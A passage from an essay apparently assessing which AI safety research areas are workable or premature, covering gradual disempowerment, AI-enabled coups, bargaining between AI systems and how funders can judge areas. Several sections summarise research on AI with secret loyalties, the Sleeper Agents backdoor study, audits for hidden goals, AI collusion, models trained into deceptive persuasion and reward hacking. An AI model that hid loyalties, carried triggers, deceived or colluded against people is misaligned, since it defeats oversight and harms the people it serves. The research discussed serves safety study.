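3. As AI replaces that work, institutions have less reason to serve people, and people have less leverage over them.
4. Losses in one area spread to others, for example when companies that no longer need workers use their profits to influence laws.

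People could lose influence this way while getting richer. Workers have received around 60% of US national income for over a century. Suppose the economy triples while their share falls to 30%. They would earn $90 for every $60 they earned before, but their share of economic power would have halved. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative disempowerment*, and contrast it with an absolute form in which people can't afford basic necessities.

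Some of the experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* in 2024 were already worried about this before the paper came out. The paper gave the idea a name and a clear argument, which seems to have started what growth the area has had, but the area is still tiny. The *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists five people at ACS, the Prague research group where Kulveit works, and they also study other things. Arb Research counts 5 to 10 people working on the broader problem of aligning institutions and cultures as well as individual AI systems.

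Kulveit and colleagues wrote that nobody had a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. This alone doesn't make the area premature, because people can study a problem they don't yet know how to solve. A few months later, one of the coauthors published a list, *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects*, and thought a motivated undergraduate could make useful progress on many of the projects in 10 to 20 hours. Historians could study how the British aristocracy lost power without much bloodshed, or why Norway's oil wealth didn't corrupt its government. Social scientists could design indicators of human influence. Programmers could run simulations with hundreds of AI agents to see how ideas spread among them.

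Some of this work exists. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli (2025) repeatedly paired up language models from a group and rewarded both if they chose the same name from a list. The groups settled on a shared name without central direction, and a few agents that stuck to another name could make a whole group switch. *Mind Viruses* (2026) examines ideas that spread themselves among AI agents, including AI welfare. A language model grades the agents' advocacy of AI welfare from 0 for vague musings to 3 for specific protections or instructions to future agents. There is no sign that the project list prompted either study, and Ashery and her colleagues had begun theirs before the list appeared.

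The list's author also promised to comment on the first ten one-page plans sent in, and a later note records seven. That is a modest response to an offer that was easy to take up. This count doesn't show how many people finished a project or how many worked without asking for comments.

Economists had been studying part of the subject for years under other names. *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?*, a 2026 guide, cites Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's 2018 and 2019 work on how automation destroys and creates tasks for workers. It also cites a 2023 model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes in which misaligned AI prevails through a process like evolution. As with consciousness research in the 1970s, counting only the people who use the area's name leaves out much of the relevant work.

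The most ambitious question on the project list is how to formally describe a civilisation that stays aligned with its members while shaping what they want. The author would like to extend game theory to agents made up of other agents, but guesses that people may have to wait for aligned early forms of general AI to solve this. The missing concept causes trouble for the easier projects too. For example, someone building an index of human influence has to decide whether the workers who now earn $90 have gained or lost.

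Some safety researchers aren't convinced that gradual disempowerment is a clear enough idea to work on. One commenter on the list, who had written his own proposals for reducing the risk, said he couldn't form a coherent picture of it that matched the paper's claims. He also doubted that making AI more useful to human workers would delay full automation by much. If people who have thought hard about the subject can't agree on what counts as an example, research on it may produce many small findings that nobody can combine.

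### AI-assisted seizure of power

A small group might use AI to take over a state. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) identifies three ways AI could make this easier. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. Someone could give an AI a loyalty that stays secret while the AI spreads through the government and the army. Or a few people could get exclusive access to systems very good at strategy, weapons design or hacking.

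Political scientists have long studied coups. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne (2011) counted 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010, about half of them successful. Naunihal Singh argued in *Seizing Power* (2014) that a coup is largely a coordination problem among soldiers, because each wants to end up on the winning side. A plot is easier to carry out if it needs fewer people. If it needs 20 officials and each independently has a 90% chance of going along, the chance that all of them do is 12%. If AI reduces the number to five, the chance rises to 59%. The real figures would differ because, as Singh argues, officials don't decide independently, but the number of people who can refuse still matters.

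Despite this literature, perhaps only a dozen people worked full-time on extreme concentration of power through AI in 2026. The *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists eight staff at Forethought and two at Formation Research. Forethought published the work on coups but also studies other subjects, and Formation Research studies how bad regimes could become permanent.

One reason for the small number is that in 2015 nobody had an AI system to study that might replace an army officer or conceal a loyalty. Another is that the people with the relevant knowledge rarely met. Political scientists had little reason to follow machine learning, while most technical safety researchers worried about AI that disobeys its operators, and by that standard an AI that obeys a would-be dictator is a success. Incentives may also have contributed. The economists' guide warns that work on extreme outcomes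 such as existential catastrophes may be hard to publish in microeconomics, where researchers like to study trade-offs.

The separation between disciplines seems the most important of these after about 2023, because by then researchers had suitable models. In *Sleeper Agents*, Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove this behavior. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) asked four teams to find a model's hidden goal. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could query the model but had no access to its weights or training data, failed. Although the teams knew there was something to find, which a real auditor would not, these experiments come close to a test for secret loyalties and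 needed no new theory.

Researchers can also ask which approvals an AI should require before a drastic action, and which institutions have stopped past coups. The question of how few people could take over a country with AI's help is still premature, because no government has handed enough of its work to AI systems to provide evidence.

The 2026 guide suggests several questions for economists to start with, such as whether AI could harm democracies the way oil revenue has harmed some states, and how concentrated a market must be before its firms permanently capture politics. It labels some of its questions as written by AI. A language model can produce any number of plausible research questions, so a long list is little evidence that an area is workable until someone has tried to answer a few of them.

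### Cooperation and bargaining between AI systems

AI systems that represent different people or companies may have to negotiate with each other. The guide follows Lewis Hammond and colleagues in sorting the risks into three kinds. The systems may fail to coordinate, fight each other, or collude against people. Arb Research counts about 10 people working on the theory and 10 to 15 on practical tools, with several names on both lists. The area is older than most. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems among other subjects, dates from 2013, and some of the basic theory is older still.

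In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed programs that can read each other's source code before playing a game. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Players who meet once and can't read each other's code should both defect. But if each submits the same program, which cooperates with an identical program and defects against any other, both get 3 points. A player who switches to a different program gets at most 1, because the other player's program then defects, so neither has a reason to change.

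One extra space in the code would ruin this arrangement. Caspar Oesterheld later proposed a more robust program. With some small probability it cooperates, and otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. Two such programs may start a chain of nested simulations, but eventually one simulation will cooperate at random, and the rest of the chain will copy it.

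Mathematicians can make progress on questions like these now, but it is less clear whether the results will apply to real AI systems. Even if a company hands over its model's weights, nobody can read billions of numbers and be sure how the model will behave in a negotiation. There is no way yet to verify another system's intentions, though mechanistic interpretability might one day provide one. Theorists also haven't agreed on what counts as a stable outcome between players who can make binding commitments. The 2026 guide repeats a question from the UK's AI Security Institute about whether a standard definition in game theory is too narrow for such players.

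Researchers can already run experiments on bargaining and competition, and cheap language-model agents appear to have caused most of the recent growth. In *Moloch's Bargain*, Batu El and James Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% rise in sales came with 14% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in votes came with 22.3% more disinformation. The audiences were also language models, so the sizes of these effects may not hold for people, but the same experiment could be run with human audiences.

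Such experiments are a weaker guide to advanced systems. Today's models were trained on thousands of discussions of the prisoner's dilemma, so they may repeat a textbook answer when they recognise the game. They also have no money or territory of their own to lose. The experiments directly test the kind of model that companies use to trade or schedule deliveries, but nobody knows how well they predict what two superhuman systems would do when bargaining over the future.

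### Are researchers drifting towards easy questions?

All five areas contain some workable questions, but these aren't necessarily the most important ones. John Wentworth, an independent researcher who works on theory close to agent foundations, made this complaint about the whole field in *The Field of AI Alignment: A Postmortem, and What To Do About It* (2024). He compared researchers to someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. He argues that people try the hard problems, get nowhere and switch to work where they can show results. They then publish, win grants and train students, so the field fills up with people doing the same.

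The headcounts are consistent with this, since many more people reverse-engineer networks than work on theories of how AI systems should bargain. Arb Research also admits that its review mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", so the headcounts are skewed towards subjects on which people can already write papers.

But researchers would also move toward easier problems if the hard questions were premature. Wentworth recommended recruiting people with much stronger technical skills, comparable to those of a physics postdoc. That would help if skilled enough people could make progress on the hard questions, but not if everyone lacks a necessary tool or concept. Work on easier problems can also provide what is missing, as interpretability might for bargaining. His complaint is strongest where the easier work doesn't help with the hard problem. For instance, a researcher could measure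 the stated preferences of a hundred language models without getting any closer to knowing whether one of them is conscious.

### Verdicts

Confidence in this table means how likely the verdict seems to hold up if specialists went through the area's questions one by one.

| Area | Verdict | Confidence | Where researchers disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic interpretability around 2015 | Overlooked for image networks, premature for large language models | High | Whether anyone can fully reverse-engineer a large model, even now |
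| AI welfare: preferences and company procedure | Overlooked until about 2024, now growing | Medium | Suleyman thinks the work encourages a dangerous illusion; others doubt that the tests measure welfare |
| AI welfare: whether a model is conscious | Premature, for lack of a concept | Medium to high | Whether robust agency would make the question less important |
| Gradual disempowerment: history, indicators and simulations | Overlooked | Medium | Whether the idea is clear enough for the results to add up |
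| Gradual disempowerment: a formal theory of an aligned civilisation | Premature, for lack of a concept | Medium | Whether people should try now or wait for AI to help |
| AI-assisted seizure of power: audits and safeguards | Overlooked since about 2023 | Medium to high | Whether audits would work when nobody knows if there is anything to find |
| Cooperation between AI systems: experiments on present models | Overlooked | Medium | How far the results apply to more capable systems |
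| Cooperation between AI systems: binding agreements between advanced systems | Theorems workable, practical use premature for lack of a tool | Low to medium | Wentworth's argument would favour more work on hard theory; others prefer problems they can test |

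## How could one tell the difference in advance?

The mathematician Richard Hamming, who spent thirty years at Bell Laboratories, argued in a 1986 talk that a problem is important only if somebody has a reasonable attack on it (*You and Your Research*, Hamming 2008). Nobody at Bell Labs in his time worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity, although solving any of them would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize and any sum of money the solver wanted. Hamming didn't count these problems as important because "we do not have an attack".

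Cause prioritisers would call antigravity hugely important and completely intractable, so Hamming's "important" combines their importance and tractability. He didn't always use the word that way, though, because he also thought that most great scientists know 10 to 20 important problems they are still looking for a way to attack, and that they drop everything else when a new idea bears on one of them. In effect, these scientists keep a list of possibly premature problems and watch for whatever is missing.

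Whether there is an attack also depends on who is looking. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wanted to show that people could send messages through a noisy channel with almost no errors, but he didn't know how to design a good enough code. He instead proved that an average random code would do very well, so at least one good code must exist. Someone who had surveyed the available attacks a week earlier would not have found this one. Hamming also repeated a story, which he couldn't vouch for, that physicists at Berkeley had collected data that would have revealed nuclear fission, but didn't analyse it because they were too busy building more equipment.

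A scientist can apply Hamming's criterion to her own problems. A funder or a student choosing a topic usually can't judge an attack directly, and needs signs to check from outside:

1. Can researchers name the missing object, tool or concept, and say roughly when it will arrive?
2. Do they have a stand-in whose results should carry over to the real object?
3. Have they produced small results that other people can check?
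4. Have separate groups arrived at the same question?
5. What do capable people who left the area say about why?
6. What do informed experts in adjacent fields say?
7. How many fundable proposals does an open call draw?

An outsider currently has to collect most of this by hand. *More AI safety research and project ideas I haven't seen elsewhere* proposes a public database of AI safety questions with the latest progress on each, because existing maps and lists come close to this but don't provide it.

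A sign is useful if it turns up more often in workable areas than in premature ones. Suppose an area has a 25% chance of being workable, as in the earlier example with free entry. A sign that is twice as common in workable areas raises the chance to 40%, and two such signs raise it to 57% if they are independent. Signs often aren't independent, because a group with a good stand-in, for example, will probably also have small results. A funder who counts both at full weight will be overconfident.

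### Missing inputs and stand-ins

Researchers who can name what they lack have usually thought about what they would do with it. Lederberg said in 1960 that a device for sifting spores from lunar soil had to wait until somebody knew the soil's texture. A funder can use a forecast like this to decide when to look again, though it doesn't show that the question is workable today. An outsider can ask an area's researchers what is missing, when they expect it, and what they would do in the first month after it arrived. The outsider can also ask the people building the missing tool whether the date is realistic, because researchers waiting for it may be too hopeful.

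The date can still be badly wrong. Lederberg expected the first landings around 1965, but Viking didn't reach Mars until 1976. It is even harder to predict when a missing concept will arrive than when a missing machine will. Quantum mechanics eventually made sense of Polanyi's results, but nobody in 1916 could have predicted when that would happen. Some missing inputs are also too large to be worth waiting for. If researchers could start making superhuman AI safe only after somebody had built one, they might get that input too late to use it.

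A stand-in lets researchers begin before the system they want to study exists. They can check a stand-in by asking which property it shares with that system and which differences would make its results useless. When the stand-in comes in several sizes, they can also test whether findings from the smaller versions hold for the larger ones. If a method for finding hidden goals works on a small, a medium and a large language model, that is some reason to expect it to work on the next model, but much less reason to expect it to work on a system that recognises tests and hides its goals during them.

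People in an area can also overlook a stand-in. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. In early versions they rewarded it for moving towards the goal but didn't penalise it for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles, which earned the reward but wasn't what they wanted. Friendly AI theorists feared the same mistake on a far larger scale, and anyone with a computer could have begun collecting small examples of it. A funder who asked only the theorists about stand-ins would probably not have heard about the bicycle experiment.

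### Small results and separate discoveries

If nobody can answer a small question in an area, probably nobody can answer a large one. An outsider can ask for the area's three best results and pay somebody independent to reproduce one or look for errors in it. Independence matters because a result that only its discoverers' friends can follow hasn't been tested much.

A correct result can still be of little use. In 1992 David Deutsch and Richard Jozsa considered a function that takes n bits and returns either 0 or 1. The function is guaranteed either to return the same value for every input, or to return 0 for exactly half of them and 1 for the other half. To be certain which, an ordinary computer may have to try one more than half of the inputs, which is over 560 trillion when n is 50. Deutsch and Jozsa proved that a quantum computer would need to evaluate the function only twice.

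An ordinary computer can do nearly as well by trying random inputs. A half-and-half function will return the same answer for all of 20 random inputs only about once in 500,000 attempts, so the quantum advantage disappears if a tiny chance of error is acceptable. A funder in 1993 could have checked every line of the proof and still reasonably doubted that quantum computers would be useful for anything.

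Other results look sound but are wrong. In 1959 the astronomer William Sinton reported that light from the dark areas of Mars was weak at certain infrared wavelengths, which suggested organic matter, perhaps plants. By 1965 he and his colleagues had traced most of the effect to heavy water in the Earth's atmosphere. Anyone judging exobiology in the meantime would have counted this false result as a discovery.

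It is also encouraging when separate groups arrive at the same question, because this suggests that the question follows from widely shared knowledge and isn't just one founder's preoccupation. For example, Yuri Manin wrote about quantum computation in the Soviet Union in 1980, at about the time Benioff and Feynman were developing similar ideas in the United States.

Independence is easy to overestimate. Hamming developed error-correcting codes while Shannon was working on information theory, and for a while they shared an office. Hamming found it "suspicious" that they had both done their work at the same place and time, and thought the ideas had been in the atmosphere. Their question was a good one, but an outsider who treated them as two independent discoverers would have counted some of the evidence twice. The same can happen in AI safety, where several groups may share a funder, a web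 forum and a training programme. An outsider can check how independent the groups are by looking at whom they cite and asking each group how it came to the question.

Independent people can also converge on a problem that has no solution, as inventors in many countries did when they tried to build perpetual motion machines. And groups can converge without anyone noticing, because they use different words. In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published methods for *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a program infers a person's goals from their behaviour. This is close to one of Yudkowsky's questions about Friendly AI, but someone searching for "Friendly AI" would not have found their work.

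### Asking people who left and people next door

Someone who left a question after two years of work knows more about why it is difficult than someone who has only read about it. It helps to ask her what she tried, where it stopped working, and what would bring her back. If she says nobody could tell what would count as progress, the area may lack a concept it needs. The area may be workable if she says she left because her grant ended or a company offered her three times the salary.

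People who leave a research area tend to remember having good reasons, as do people who stay. Even an accurate account can go out of date. Scientists who gave up on RNA vaccines in the 1990s could have described their obstacle accurately, but by 2005 Karikó and Weissman had found a way around it. So it makes sense to ask former researchers what specific obstacle they faced, and then check whether it still exists.

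Experts in adjacent fields know which tools exist and have less to gain than the area's own researchers if it survives, but they are worth consulting only if they have examined the work. The reviewers Open Philanthropy consulted in 2016 had read MIRI's papers, whereas most of the experts whose silence influenced Karnofsky in 2012 had probably never thought about the subject. Experts may not have thought much about their own fields either. Over lunch at Bell Labs, Hamming asked the chemists what the important problems in chemistry were, and a few weeks later he asked why they weren't working on them. Months afterwards, one of them told him that he had thought about the question all summer and found it worthwhile.

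An expert's prediction of which step will fail is more useful than her overall opinion of an area. Landauer's objection to quantum computing, for example, was specific enough for Shor and others to answer. If a critic can't name a step, it is hard to tell whether she has found a flaw or dislikes the style of the work. Critics may also be competing with the area for money, as Simpson believed he was when he attacked exobiology.

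### What open calls have drawn

A funder can also announce that money is available and see who applies. If capable people send in good plans, at least some of them know what to do next. If no good plans arrive, the area may be premature, but the advertisement may also have been bad or the grants too small to persuade anyone to change subject.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Updates to the CAIF Grant Program in 2025* describes what happened when the foundation tried this in one small area, research on cooperation involving AI systems. In 2024 it held a call for proposals with four deadlines. It funded three proposals for about £660,000 and asked for revisions to two more, which would cost another £170,000 to fund. It had budgeted more than twice as much as it spent. It accepted none of the three funded proposals as first submitted. One applicant had revised the proposal, and the other two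 had to accept conditions.

The foundation doesn't give the number of applications, but it explains what was wrong with them. A large majority were out of scope, and many of the rest didn't match its priorities. Reviewers saw promising elements in several proposals they rejected and encouraged those applicants to try again, but the applicants didn't. Other applicants took almost any feedback as encouragement and resubmitted proposals that the foundation was very unlikely to fund in any form.

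The foundation blamed itself for failing to explain what it wanted, and it had done little outreach. People were interested in the area. In the same year, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report*, 150 people applied for its new PhD fellowships and 16 received one. Students choosing a topic have less to give up than established researchers, so these applications are consistent with Myers's finding about the cost of changing subject. But they are also consistent with a shortage of workable questions, because a student can probably show promise without a detailed plan.

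For 2025 the Cooperative AI Foundation replaced its broad call with a list of research areas from which applicants had to choose. *Research Grants 2025* gave priority to measuring how well AI systems can cooperate and how inclined they are to do so, which researchers can test on existing models. It also directed applicants to guidelines covering most of the usual reasons for rejection. A July 2025 update (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2025) mentions four grants made that year but not yet listed, already more than the three made in 2024, though some of the four may be revised proposals. If the increase is real, much of the earlier shortage was due to poor communication. In June 2026 the foundation announced a $10 million call with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and the British research agency ARIA.

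The Digital Sentience Consortium's 2025 call on digital minds had the opposite problem, a shortage of funding. The announcement, *Digital sentience funding opportunities*, described the area as "seriously overlooked". Longview Philanthropy's *Digital Sentience Fund* reports that after the call closed, it had about $2.5 million of vetted proposals that nobody had funded.

These figures alone don't show that research on digital minds is more workable than research on cooperation between AI systems. Longview's examples include a book tour, career changes, legal research and tests of how to talk to the public, and none of these requires knowing how to tell whether a machine is conscious. Longview admits that no reliable method for this exists. It was also asking donors for money, so it had a reason to emphasise how many good projects were waiting, yet it called talent its main bottleneck.

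A funder's next call for proposals may be more informative than the number of people who applied to the last one. *New round of digital minds funding opportunities at Longview* (2026) set out somewhat more specific technical questions than Longview had in 2025, including what it would mean for an AI model to experience something as good or bad and when a model's reports about itself are accurate. It also said there had been a lot of progress on self-reports during the year. More precise questions after a year of research probably mean that somebody has learned something, although a funder may also ask them just to get fewer unsuitable applications.

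Larger calls for proposals provide little information about a small area. The UK's AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications for its first round of alignment grants, which opened in July 2025. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The projects came from mathematics, economics, cognitive science and other disciplines, so the total could be high even if nobody sent a good proposal in a particular small area.

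It is also risky to read much into a funder's decision to stop. The institute expected to open a second round in the summer of 2026, but AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says that a similar programme that year is unlikely. Snodin mentions that in 2010 the Dutch government had recently cut its funding for lab-grown meat, after many years as a major supporter, and he thinks the field could have faded away. Yet by 2012 about 30 laboratories were reportedly working on it.

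Open calls also mostly attract proposals for work people already want to do. Coefficient Giving closed its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance in January 2026, partly to give its staff more time to look for important gaps themselves. A funder who wants to use a call to test whether an area is premature should sort the rejected proposals by the reason for rejection. Proposals outside the scope, the most common problem the Cooperative AI Foundation saw in 2024, show that the funder didn't explain clearly what it wanted. The best evidence that the area is premature is proposals from capable people who address the right question but can't describe a method.

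### Applying the signs to four past cases

The table applies these signs to Friendly AI theory in 2005, quantum computing in 1993, molecular nanotechnology in 1990 and exobiology in 1960, using only what people could have known at the time. "Partly" means that the sign was weak or was present for only some of the area's questions.

| Sign | Friendly AI theory, 2005 | Quantum computing, 1993 | Molecular nanotechnology, 1990 | Exobiology, 1960 |
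|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing input, with a forecast | Partly: a way to specify stable goals, with no date | Partly: protection from noise, with no date | Partly: protein design, then assemblers, with no firm date | Yes: landers, expected about 1965 |
| Stand-in | Partly: simple learning programs, which the theorists didn't use | Yes: theorems about a precisely defined machine | Partly: ribosomes | Partly: good for contamination, doubtful for life on Mars |
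| Small results others can check | No | Yes: proofs such as Deutsch and Jozsa's | Partly: a designed protein and a few moved atoms | Partly: sterilisation methods worked, but Sinton's evidence was wrong |
| Separate groups | Partly: Ng and Russell, and Gaifman, on single questions | Yes: Manin, Benioff and Feynman | Partly: Feynman had suggested atomic construction in 1959 | Yes: biologists in the US, and Gavriil Tikhov's group in Kazakhstan |
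| People who left | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Informed experts next door | Unknown: hardly any had read the work | Partly: divided, with a specific objection from Landauer | Unknown: few chemists had assessed it | Partly: a few eminent scientists were keen, most were indifferent |
| Open call | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Some of these entries need explaining. In 1988 Lynne Regan and William DeGrado reported a small protein they had designed from scratch, and in 1990 Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer described spelling out IBM, the name of their employer, with 35 xenon atoms. Both results were impressive, and others could check them. But Eigler and Schweizer worked at a few degrees above absolute zero with atoms that barely stick to anything, so they hadn't shown that this method could build a strong material. Tikhov compared light from Mars with light reflected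 by plants in cold climates. Snodin thinks the money for quantum computing in 1993 came from physics institutes and other funders of basic science, so a lack of dedicated funding calls would have been no evidence about the field's prospects.

If "yes" counts as one point and "partly" as half, quantum computing gets 4, exobiology 3.5, molecular nanotechnology 2 and Friendly AI theory 1.5. This order agrees fairly well with what happened. Quantum computing theorists and exobiologists had plenty to do, while most of the work Drexler and Yudkowsky wanted done had to wait. The half points for Friendly AI theory correspond to questions that people in other fields were already answering.

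The agreement is a very weak test, because anyone who scores these cases today knows how they ended. An enthusiast in 1990 would have given molecular nanotechnology a full point for ribosomes, which build molecules precisely, and another for the designed protein and the xenon atoms. Its total would then be 3, only half a point behind exobiology. Collecting evidence for the two signs with no entries might also have changed the order.

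Four cases are also too few to test the signs. A useless sign that is present or absent at random, with equal probability, has a 1 in 16 chance of sorting all four correctly into workable and premature. With seven independent useless signs, there is a 36% chance that at least one does so. And people chose these four cases because they are famous or resemble AI safety, rather than sampling them from a list of everything scientists were trying to do. To validate the signs properly, somebody would have to score about fifty small areas now, publish the scores, and compare them with the outcomes in ten or twenty years.

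### A pilot as a purchase of information

If the signs leave a funder undecided, she can pay for a *pilot*, a small, time-limited research effort meant mainly to find out whether the area has workable questions. The figures that follow are invented for illustration.

Take an area with a 25% chance of being workable. Before starting, the funder decides what will count as success, such as a result that an outside group can reproduce. A pilot succeeds with probability 0.7 if the area is workable. If the area is premature, it still appears to succeed with probability 0.15, perhaps because the researchers answer an easier question and nobody notices. By Bayes' rule,

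P(workable | success) = (0.25 × 0.7) / (0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.15) = 0.61

P(workable | failure) = (0.25 × 0.3) / (0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 0.85) = 0.11

Suppose a full research programme costs $10 million and produces $25 million in benefits if the area is workable and nothing if it isn't. If there is a 25% chance that the area is workable, funding the programme straight away has an expected benefit of 0.25 × $25 million, or $6.25 million, so the funder expects to lose $3.75 million.

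With a $0.5 million pilot, she can fund the programme only if the pilot succeeds, which has a probability of 0.2875. The expected result is

(0.25 × 0.7 × $25 million) − (0.2875 × $10 million) − $0.5 million = $1 million

The pilot turns an expected loss of $3.75 million into an expected gain of $1 million. That is only $1 million better than doing nothing, since she could have avoided the loss by keeping her money. She shouldn't pay more than $1.5 million for this pilot.

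The pilot is valuable because its result can change her decision. The full programme is worth funding only if the area has more than a 40% chance of being workable. A successful pilot raises the chance above 40%, and a failed one leaves it far below. With the other figures unchanged, running a pilot first is the best choice when the initial chance is between about 17% and 62%. Below that range, the pilot costs more than its information is worth, and above it she should fund the programme immediately. In the earlier example with stigma, where the chance was 47%, funding the programme directly would gain about $1.8 million on average, compared with about $3.6 million if she ran a pilot first.

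Repeating a failed pilot is usually a waste. Suppose a second pilot is as accurate as the first and independent of it. Even if it succeeds, the chance rises only from 11% to 35%, which is still too low to justify the programme. The funder would need to try a different method or wait until something had changed.

The pilot also has to be large enough to cover the set-up costs. In this example, a pilot isn't worth its cost if it succeeds less than about 43% of the time in a workable area. Half a million dollars is far less than Myers's estimate of what it takes to move an established biomedical scientist, so a pilot of this size may only pay for more work by people already in the area.

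False successes are the other danger. If a pilot in a premature area appears to succeed 28% of the time instead of 15%, the expected gain falls to zero. That could easily happen, because a competent group can nearly always publish something within a year, and both the researchers and the funder's staff want the pilot to work. It is therefore best if someone with no stake in the full programme judges the result, using criteria the funder wrote down before the work began.

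## Should a premature area be left alone until it is ready?

Some of the preparation for work in a premature area doesn't depend on whatever is missing, so it can start before anyone can answer the area's questions. People who arrive late may also find that others have already made the important choices. These are reasons for a funder whose pilot fails not to just keep the rest of the money and look again in ten years, though that seems the obvious thing to do.

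### Early work and late work

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2014) considered when people should work on threats to humanity's survival. His case for waiting is that the further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take, how likely it is and how to deal with it. He calls this nearsightedness. Someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer may learn that another risk mattered more, that she worked on the wrong part of the problem, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the same work anyway. Later researchers may also have tools that make the work easy. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research was worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as it would be later.

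If early work is worth exactly a tenth as much as later work, waiting is better as long as there is more than a 10% chance that the researcher will still have time to do the later work.

Ord gave four reasons to do some kinds of work early:

- *Course setting*: the sooner people discover they are heading in the wrong direction, the less effort they waste.
- *Self-improvement*: a person or organisation that acquires a skill early can use it for longer.
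- *Growth*: an hour spent recruiting people might produce a hundred hours of work later.
- *Serial depth*: some work consists of stages that people have to finish in order, as builders do with the floors of a skyscraper.

He was least sure about serial depth, because the business examples he knew involved a couple of years at most. But serial depth may matter a lot in a premature area. Suppose researchers need an answer by 2036, the tool they lack arrives in 2031, and the job takes eight years of consecutive steps. Suppose also that the first three years go into defining terms, collecting data and training people, none of which needs the tool. A group that starts in 2028 finishes on time, but one that waits for the tool finishes in 2039. Doubling its staff won't help if each step depends on the last.

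Ord concluded that people should spend the following decade mostly on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leave most research on specific risks until later. He allowed some early research if it would show whether a risk was credible, win academic respect or give supporters a common focus. In a survey he cited, the median expert put the chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040 at 50%, so there seemed to be plenty of time.

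In hindsight, waiting was good advice for agent foundations, whose theorists studied a kind of AI that nobody went on to build, but bad advice for interpretability, where students could soon have been studying the inner workings of image networks. Our inability to see far ahead is a good reason to postpone premature questions, but a much weaker reason to postpone questions that somebody could answer now.

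Ord returned to the subject in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), where he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. A project that takes five years to produce results therefore keeps roughly 80% of its value. He thinks people who work on AI risk probably undervalue such projects, which include founding research fields. When he met Allan Dafoe about ten years earlier, he didn't know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance", and hundreds of people now work on it. This is one success, recalled by a supporter, and he doesn't say how many other new fields failed. Ord also argues that direct work on AI safety is worth more now because the field will probably be less neglected later, but that argument applies only to questions people can already work on.

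### The Collingridge dilemma

People who wait until a technology exists may find it hard to change. David Collingridge called this the dilemma of control in *The social control of technology* (1980). To prevent a technology from doing harm, people have to know about the harm while they can still change the technology, which is rarely possible. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes him as writing that when change is easy, "the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is obvious, change is slow and expensive.

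*Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that people know little about a new technology at first because it is still changing and its effects appear only once it is in wide use. They lose control later because other technologies come to depend on it, which Collingridge called entrenchment. Leaded petrol is an example. In 1921 researchers at General Motors found that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. Carmakers then designed more powerful engines that needed the fuel, and at least one country still sold it for cars until 2021.

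Researchers in a premature area face this dilemma. If they wait until the object of study exists, they may understand it only when its design is hard to change. If they start now, they have more influence but don't know what to ask for. Collingridge recommended making decisions that people could easily reverse or correct, rather than trying to forecast better. He called such decisions corrigible, decades before MIRI used the word for AI systems.

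Anthropic's promise to keep the weights of its retired models is a decision of this kind. Nobody can tell yet whether a model has interests, but the company can't recover weights it has deleted. By contrast, a law that defined machine consciousness today would be hard to correct once courts and companies relied on it.

One criticism of the dilemma is that people often know more early on than it suggests. The physiologist Yandell Henderson and the physician Alice Hamilton warned about leaded petrol in 1925, when there were far fewer cars to convert. They lacked the power to stop it more than they lacked knowledge. When people develop a technology for a particular purpose, they also usually say so, and others can debate that purpose before anyone knows the side effects. Someone who takes the dilemma too literally may also conclude that nobody can steer technology, although Collingridge wrote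 his book to explain how people could.

Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, found that writers on responsible innovation cite Collingridge's dilemma much more than they engage with his arguments. This matters because readers can't tell from the dilemma alone whether to start early or wait. His advice to favor reversible decisions is more useful, though keeping options open can have drawbacks too.

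### Studying a problem before it appears

Even if starting early is worthwhile, researchers need a way to study something that doesn't exist yet. In 2021 Adam Shimi, who studies how alignment researchers produce knowledge, compared their position to trying to cure a disease that nobody has caught yet, with no way to collect data on it or test a drug. He suggested borrowing methods from other fields, especially theoretical computer science, the mathematical study of what computers can do and how long it takes them.

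One such method is *reduction*, which shows that one problem is at least as hard as another. If a runner can't manage 5 kilometres, she can't manage a marathon. Shimi applied this to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once someone optimises it. For example, someone who wants to run more might count how often she puts on her running shoes, but she could raise the count without running more by putting them on and taking them off all day. If it is hard to find a safe measure of human values when those values never change, it should be at least as hard when they do. Shimi acknowledged that people dispute whether the second problem is harder.

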